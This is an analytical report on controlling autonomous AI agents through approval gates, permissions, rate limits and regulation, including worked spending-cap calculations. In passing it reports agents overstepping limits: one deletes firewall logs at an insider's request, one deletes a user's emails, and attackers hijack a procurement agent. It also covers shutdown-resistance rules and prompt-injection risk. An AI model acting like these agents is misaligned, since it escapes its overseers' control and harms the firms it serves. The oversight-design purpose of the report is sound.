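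The requirement of a safe state suits agents well, because a payroll agent that stops halfway through its payments has halted but is not in a safe state. But the article sets no time limit for the halt and does not mention sub-agents, queued jobs or credentials. A stop button that closed a chat window while a script kept emailing suppliers would hardly achieve the article's purpose, but a regulator would have to argue this from its general wording. The overseers' powers also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article is most exact about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in policing and border control where the law considers this disproportionate.

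The Five Eyes agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples include resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. A web-browsing agent sends data out with every request, so applying the last example literally would produce dozens of approval prompts, which people stop reading. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it installs the patch and destroys the evidence.

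It is unclear whether Anthropic's auto mode, in which a separate model reviews most of a coding agent's actions, fits the agencies' advice. The agent doesn't decide when to ask for approval, but no person decides case by case either. The advice could allow this if the reviewing model only applied rules its designers wrote, but the model also has to judge whether the user's words authorized an action.

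The texts also treat careless approval differently. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. IMDA recommends measuring it, for example by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, but a manager who approves a $17,400 order in half a second has probably not read it. IMDA also advises refusing actions by default when no supervisor is available.

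In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, an automation company, turned this advice into fixed rules. It scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent works without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

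### Access: the most developed part

The Five Eyes agencies devote more of their advice to identity and permissions than to any other control. They recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, receive credentials only when it needs them, and authenticate again before every privileged action. They also recommend that agents be unable to change their own permissions, and that any delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

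The agencies illustrate the risk with a procurement agent much like the office manager's. An organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

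Singapore's framework is less detailed about credentials but clearer about which kind of limit to choose. IMDA tells organisations to prefer deterministic limits, meaning fixed rules that give the same answer every time, over limits that depend on a model's judgement. This is partly because a rule in the system applies to all users, however they word their prompts. Where a firm has to use a less reliable limit, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review. In May 2026, it applied this preference to OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. It advised enforcing approval in the system because an agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

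IMDA's case studies also show how little a voluntary framework constrains companies. The framework recommends least privilege, yet it features a company, Stability Solutions, that gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate across teams. The company is stricter with its public-facing agent, which has a separate, curated memory and receives outsiders' messages only after an employee has vetted them. This may be a reasonable judgement about risk, but an attacker who got a malicious document to one of the internal agents would benefit from its broad access.

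OWASP adds the idea of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0, which sells identity software, presents it as a step beyond least privilege. If the purchasing agent has permission to order laptops for up to $30,000, least privilege limits which suppliers and accounts it can use. Under least agency, the designer also decides whether the agent should place the order itself or only prepare one for the manager. The difference between the two principles is close to IMDA's distinction between action space and autonomy.

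Least agency is harder to apply than least privilege, because a program can count the operations a permission allows but nobody has a comparable unit for autonomy. The OWASP list is also a catalogue of risks, and its evidence comes from a young field. In a comment published with the list, Tal Skverer of the security company Astrix described agents in real use as still at an early stage (OWASP, 2025). The list usefully treats human approval as something an attacker can exploit, since one of its ten risks is that a persuasive agent talks a person into an unsafe action.

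The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problems, but by early 2026 it had published mostly proposals and questions. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, NIST asked, among other things, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It also began an initiative on agent standards that month. NIST standards are generally voluntary for private firms, but federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and companies often adopt it to win government contracts.

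### Objectives and rates

Security organisations have written about passwords, permissions and supervision for decades, but their advice on agents has little detail on rate limits. The Five Eyes guidance includes one recommendation on them, under performance monitoring, and a mention in an appendix. IMDA offers them as an example of a control that works while the agent runs. Neither text covers what to count, when to check a budget or how several agents can share one. OWASP goes further by recommending ceilings on cost and use that slow or cut off an agent, but it leaves firms to set the figures.

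Besides "do-not-do" rules, the Five Eyes agencies recommend using cryptographic checks to confirm that nobody has altered the task's definition, and comparing the agent's current objective with an approved version before it acts. These measures would help against prompt injection and goal drift, but they would not catch a badly written objective. For example, an approved instruction to maximise uptime would pass every check. Neither the agencies nor IMDA explain how to write a test of completion for an individual task.

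Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not cover permissions, although other articles require risk management and cybersecurity in general terms. The detail on oversight is mostly about approving actions, with far less on stopping an agent that is already running.

Rules could be more specific about rates even if no single figure suits every agent. The US market access rule, for example, requires brokers to have a cap but doesn't choose the number. A similar rule for agents could require a firm to choose a spending limit and enforce it in software before each purchase.

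The Five Eyes agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the process may be safer. These limits are much stricter than common practice, in which coding agents work on live systems and purchasing agents spend money. They also fit awkwardly with the agencies' opening observation that critical infrastructure and defence organisations increasingly use agents. The agencies present their caution as temporary, until security practices and standards mature, but they give no test for when that has happened.

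### Rules for the model itself

Microsoft's draft code of conduct sets requirements for how its AI models behave. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. It also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls the code a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It was asking for comments on the draft, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026).

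The rule about failing a task addresses a common fault in agents, which often try to get around obstacles. But a written rule only describes what training aims for, and a model may not follow it. The code also needs a way to determine whose stop orders are valid.

Other laboratories have made similar commitments. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or decline to take part, but may not resist correction or shutdown through deception or sabotage. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its *Frontier Safety Framework* to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks a similar danger, which it calls loss of control.

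OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, is unusually specific about objectives. Under its September 2025 version, an agent working with long-term autonomy should first agree on a scope with the user. The scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, acceptable side effects such as money spent or messages sent, and the points at which the agent must pause for approval. It must also set a time at which the agent stops unless the user renews the scope. This is close to the bounded task described earlier, with a budget and a deadline. The weakness is that the model has to apply the scope itself unless other software enforces it.

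Companies can also bind their customers by contract. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, which is separate from the draft for its models, sets requirements for all applications that customers build with its AI services, including those that act autonomously. Breaking these requirements breaches the customer's agreement with Microsoft, which gives them more force than the voluntary guidance. But Microsoft decides whether to enforce them, and a person harmed by a customer's agent may have no claim under the agreement.

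### What US state laws require instead

US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, mainly require large developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law does not require an approval gate, a spending cap or a stop time.

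New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further on checking compliance by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

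These laws and the EU's duty cover different things. A frontier developer in California must publish its plans for catastrophic risk even if nobody uses its model for hiring. A small European company that sells a hiring agent must provide for human oversight even if its model is ordinary. Neither set of rules would require the office manager's firm to limit its purchasing agent.

### Whether the controls should be mandatory

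One argument for legal requirements is that the people an agent may harm, such as job applicants and hospital patients, cannot choose how many permissions it has, while the firm that can choose may save money by choosing badly. Careful firms may also lose business to careless ones, since some of the most protective controls make agents complete fewer tasks. Firms can easily neglect voluntary limits, as Knight Capital did with its unenforced $2 million limit. AI companies have sometimes called for legal requirements too. In 2023, Microsoft urged governments to require "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

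Opponents reply that the human oversight the law requires may not work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 relies on oversight without evidence that it is effective. That claim is too sweeping, since reviewers catch some errors, and one refused the malicious code in the AI Security Institute's incident. But fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If a firm can comply by having a tired employee click "approve", the law may give the firm someone to blame without making anyone safer.

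Another objection concerns timing. Models and products change within months, while the EU has already had to postpone its rules because the supporting standards were late. A detailed rule might lock in today's approval prompts just as better methods appear, and small firms would find the paperwork hardest to afford. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* partly answers this objection with criteria for adjusting oversight, cybersecurity and other controls to the risk. Under this approach, an agent that sorts meeting notes would need very few controls, far fewer than one that orders a hospital's medicines.

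The objections are much stronger against a duty to have a person watching than against duties that an inspector can test. An inspector can start a harmless agent, tell it to stop and time how long it takes, or submit an order above the spending cap and see whether the software refuses it. The result does not depend on how attentive an employee was that day, and the firm can change its methods as long as it still passes. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could ask a provider to demonstrate that they can. For high-risk uses, the case for making such tests compulsory seems stronger than the case against. A firm whose agent buys office laptops would bear most of the loss from a mistake, so it has a good reason to limit the agent even without a law.

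## How tight to set the limits

To limit its purchasing agent, the office manager's firm has to choose actual numbers. Suppose the ordering tool refuses any purchase above $1,500, the token bucket keeps its earlier settings of five purchases at once and two more an hour, and two hours pass between the agent's first mistake and a halt. The most the agent can spend by mistake is the price cap times the number of purchases the bucket allows in that time:

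$1,500 × (5 + 2 × 2) = $13,500

That is nine bad purchases, but the same settings slow down good ones. If the agent orders the 20 laptops one at a time, five go through immediately and the other 15 take 7.5 hours.

### Changing one control at a time

| Change | Most the agent can buy by mistake | Time to order 20 laptops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 purchases, $13,500 | 7.5 hours |
| Price cap of $750 instead of $1,500 | 9 purchases, $6,750 | Never, because the laptops cost about $1,500 |
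| One purchase at once instead of five | 5 purchases, $7,500 | 9.5 hours |
| One more purchase an hour instead of two | 7 purchases, $10,500 | 15 hours |
| One hour to a halt instead of two | 7 purchases, $10,500 | 7.5 hours |

Halving the price cap gives the most protection but makes the task impossible. The cap should therefore stay where it is, just above the highest price the task requires.

Of the changes that still let the agent finish, the smaller bucket protects the firm most. It prevents four bad purchases and delays the order by two hours, or half an hour for each purchase prevented. Halving the refill rate delays it by 3.75 hours for each. Halting the agent sooner doesn't delay the order, but the firm has to pay for better monitoring. If the firm can halt the agent within an hour, it could also raise the refill rate to four purchases an hour. The worst case would again be $13,500,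 but the order would take only 3.75 hours.

This calculation leaves out the effects of the other controls. A clear brief makes the first mistake less likely. A manager who approves the whole basket before any order goes out may catch a mistake with a single prompt. Restricting the agent to approved suppliers affects how much money the firm can recover. If the supplier takes back all nine laptops for a 10% restocking fee, the firm loses $1,350, whereas a fraudulent seller would keep the full $13,500.

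Two hours may be optimistic. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Trellix, a security vendor, in which 600 security chiefs estimated that their companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. The estimates cover incidents caused by employees as well as by AI, so they are only a rough guide to how long a purchasing error would last. In seven hours, the agent could make 19 bad purchases, and only its $30,000 budget would stop it half an hour later. To limit the damage to nine purchases over 15 hours, the firm would have to cut the refill rate to one purchase every 3.75 hours, and the laptop order would then take more than two days.

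These figures are illustrative. The method fails when harm is irreversible or has no price, as when a system emails employees' home addresses to the wrong company. The firm has to prevent such actions by restricting permissions or requiring approval.

### Why usefulness pulls the other way

Much of an agent's value comes from working for a long time without supervision, and agents can now do this on much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable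 answers.

If an agent stops for approval ten times during a task of more than three working days and the manager takes half an hour to answer each time, the agent loses five hours, and more if it asks overnight.

Agents are also useful because they take steps nobody planned. Suppose suppliers can deliver only 12 laptops by Friday, but the firm has eight unused ones in a storeroom. An agent with only a mailbox and an ordering tool can't find them, and the manager probably wouldn't have thought to give it access to the firm's inventory.

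METR's results also give reasons to be careful. By definition, a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon. Models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter in real work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Long unsupervised runs therefore make most sense for work that software can check, such as code with good tests. The 27-hour figure is also most relevant to this kind of work.

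### When output outruns review

Faster agents also give people more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI, measured by pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests.

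Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have approved most of the extra pull requests without it.

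The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that the company needed less human review, perhaps because automated reviewers caught the obvious faults. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems, which can take months to appear. The company also let developers use AI tools without spending limits, so its experience may not be typical.

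Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code reviews at 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from people who operated fleets of agents. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole difference. The gap between ordinary AI-written code and other code disappeared after the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, which suggests that running many agents at once matters more than using AI at all.

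### How many organisations have dropped the sign-off

Illumio, which sells software for isolating parts of a network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. It found that 70% of organisations now let AI make decisions that required human approval a year ago (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. About a quarter said AI had taken or triggered an unauthorised action.

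The 70% figure includes any organisation that has dropped approval for even a few minor decisions, so it does not show that most agents work without supervision. On more specific questions, only 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes unsupervised, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access.

Darktrace, another security vendor, found even more caution about letting AI act against threats. Only 14% of security professionals let it take some actions on its own, while 70% required a person's approval. Both surveys can be right, because a firm may let an agent answer routine requests but not disconnect a server.

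A third survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five types of AI, between 54% and 59% said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without approval. Letting a system act within defined rules can be good practice if software enforces the rules, so these percentages do not measure carelessness. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, quotes the head of the consulting firm Avanade on the findings but does not name a sponsor.

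Evidence about enforcement also comes from a vendor and is less reassuring. Netskope (2026), which sells security software, reports that 73% of organisations surveyed had deployed AI tools but only 7% had governance that enforced policy in real time. Vendors have an interest in alarming results, but the Illumio survey suggests that many firms have taken people out of some decisions without first making sure they can trace what the agent does.

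### Sorting actions by risk

The usual compromise is to set different limits for different actions, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each action. Dayos's agent, for example, handles 60% of IT requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and does not handle the remaining 10%.

In IMDA's account, the first tier includes password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the request is closed. The second tier includes repairing faulty connections between systems, and the third includes changes to live software and to permissions. Dayos introduced the system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. But Dayos sells the platform behind the agent, and the account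 includes no error rates.

Some of these classifications look doubtful. Dayos treats every action in the first tier as reversible, so that staff can correct mistakes without lasting damage. An administrator can cancel a password reset, but if an impostor requested it, they may already have read the victim's email. The confirmation step doesn't help, because the impostor would confirm the request. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks, so a mistake could stand for two weeks or go unnoticed. The question "Can anyone undo it?" should cover the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

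For the purchasing agent, the same three questions might give these limits:

| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Can a person review each one? | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | It wastes some time | Yes | No, there are too many searches | No approval, but a cap on searches |
| Order one laptop from an approved supplier | The firm has the wrong machine | Usually, for a fee | Yes, but the prompts would add up | No approval within the price cap, rate limit and budget |
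| Buy from a new supplier | The firm may lose its money | Perhaps not | Yes, these orders are rare | Approval |
| End the lease on the old laptops | Staff may have no machines | Only if the leasing company agrees | Yes | Approval, after the new laptops arrive |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a thief | Often not | Yes, but a forged request may look genuine | No access |

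Human approval suits actions that are rare enough for a person to examine and clear enough for that person to judge. If an action is dangerous and nobody can review it properly, the firm should block the agent from taking it or find a less dangerous way to do the job, because an approval prompt doesn't make the action safe. Someone also has to check combinations of actions, since an agent could spend $15,000 through ten purchases that each look minor.

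### Widening autonomy as a record builds

Limits that suit an agent in its first week may be too strict after a year of good work. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each kind of work. Each row records how independently the agent may take each action, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, what would reopen the decision, and when the row expires. An agent that removes phishing emails, for example, might read every mailbox freely but need approval to delete anything, because it could delete a legitimate message.

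The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. Starting with broad access and tightening it later seems to work badly. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says firms put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes" (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). People notice when a new restriction breaks something that used to work. If the firm starts with narrow access, people who need more ask for it, and someone can consider each request.

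A good record is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the purchasing agent places n orders without a serious mistake. If each order has the same independent probability p of a serious mistake, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean orders, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The agent would need about 30,000 clean orders, or 23 years at 25 orders a week, to show that serious mistakes happen in fewer than one order in 10,000.

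Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that future orders will resemble past ones. A new model may behave differently, so the firm should review the agent's limits whenever the model changes. An attacker can also wait until the firm has given the agent more authority. Summer Yue's email agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before it started deleting messages from her real one.

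A record built under supervision can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. If the manager refused six of the 300 orders because they were wrong, the firm lost no money, but the agent still made six mistakes. The firm should count those refusals as mistakes before it removes the approval gate.

An agent's record can therefore justify giving it more freedom where mistakes are common enough to measure and small enough to recover from. After 300 correct orders, the manager could reasonably stop approving single laptops from approved suppliers, since the price cap and budget would limit the damage if this proved a mistake. The same record is very little help in deciding whether the agent should be able to change suppliers' bank details.

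### Containment, human control or enforced limits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations, for now, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment, resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The evidence supports this for irreversible actions, because a few months' experience is too little to establish a very low failure rate, but it is weaker for restricting agents to low-risk work altogether. The software company that He and colleagues studied got much more output with no sudden rise in reversed changes, and a firm that kept agents away from its code would give up most of that gain. An agent can also do important work at low risk if it prepares changes on a copy and cannot publish them.

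Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code beyond any limits set in advance, and they favour partly autonomous agents that leave people some control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported thousands of incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

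The argument against removing every limit is strong, because few useful tasks require an agent with no limits, and one such agent could do more damage than any firm could repair. But the argument doesn't establish how much autonomy is too much for an agent with some limits. The 1980 example also shows how demanding good oversight is. The staff could compare separate sources of information, whereas a manager who reads only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against. Mitchell and colleagues' position is therefore most convincing where the person in control has independent evidence and enough time to use it.

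Others think human approval cannot keep up. Enterprises will soon deploy agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale. Nandakumara argues that firms should strictly limit what an agent can reach and enforce those limits in software, because trying to anticipate everything it might do is "a losing battle".

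The fall in substantive code review and the evidence that people become less careful after many prompts both support this view. If each of a firm's 1,000 agents asked for approval ten times a day and each answer took 30 seconds, answering would take more than 83 hours a day, or at least ten full-time staff. Enforced limits don't become less reliable with repeated use, and extending them to another agent takes little extra work.

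But software cannot take over all of the reviewers' work. A price cap can block a $2,000 laptop, but a reviewer still has to judge whether a $1,400 one suits the design team. Agents also completed fewer tasks in tests under the stricter permission systems. And people still have to set the limits, which many firms seem reluctant to do. In the Illumio survey, 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

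For routine actions, the case for enforced limits is the strongest of the three. A firm with 1,000 agents can still have people review the few actions that are severe and hard to undo. If each agent proposed one such action a month, ten reviewers would see about five each per working day, which leaves enough time to check each properly.

### When users go around the controls

Strict limits on an agent protect a firm only if its employees use that agent. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 31% of respondents said unapproved AI tools were in use at their companies, and 32% believed people used AI in ways the compliance team would not approve. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading business information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk, and said "blocking access doesn't work".

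An unapproved agent can be much more dangerous than an approved one with loose limits. Suppose the firm reduces the purchasing agent's bucket from five to one, which lowers the worst case from $13,500 to $7,500, but some employees get impatient and give an unapproved agent a company card with a $30,000 limit. If the chance of an error stays the same, the average worst case rises above $13,500 once more than about 27% of employees switch. The unapproved agent may also have access to the employee's whole mailbox, and the firm cannot stop an agent it doesn't know about.

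The survey does not show that strict controls cause employees to use unapproved tools, because it did not compare strict firms with lenient ones. Employees may also choose an unapproved tool because it is better or because their employer offers none. The Canadian manager was talking about blocked access, not a spending cap on an agent the firm provides. But slow approval is a plausible cause, since 87% of respondents wanted AI projects authorised faster. Most of that group also wanted more effective controls.

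The firm can reduce the temptation by choosing limits that cause little delay for the protection they give. In the laptop example, halting the agent an hour sooner prevents as many bad purchases as halving the refill rate, and employees would hardly notice the earlier halt. The firm could also give employees a quick way to request a higher limit that applies to a particular order and expires on a set date, and record these requests. A limit that blocks legitimate orders every week is probably too tight.
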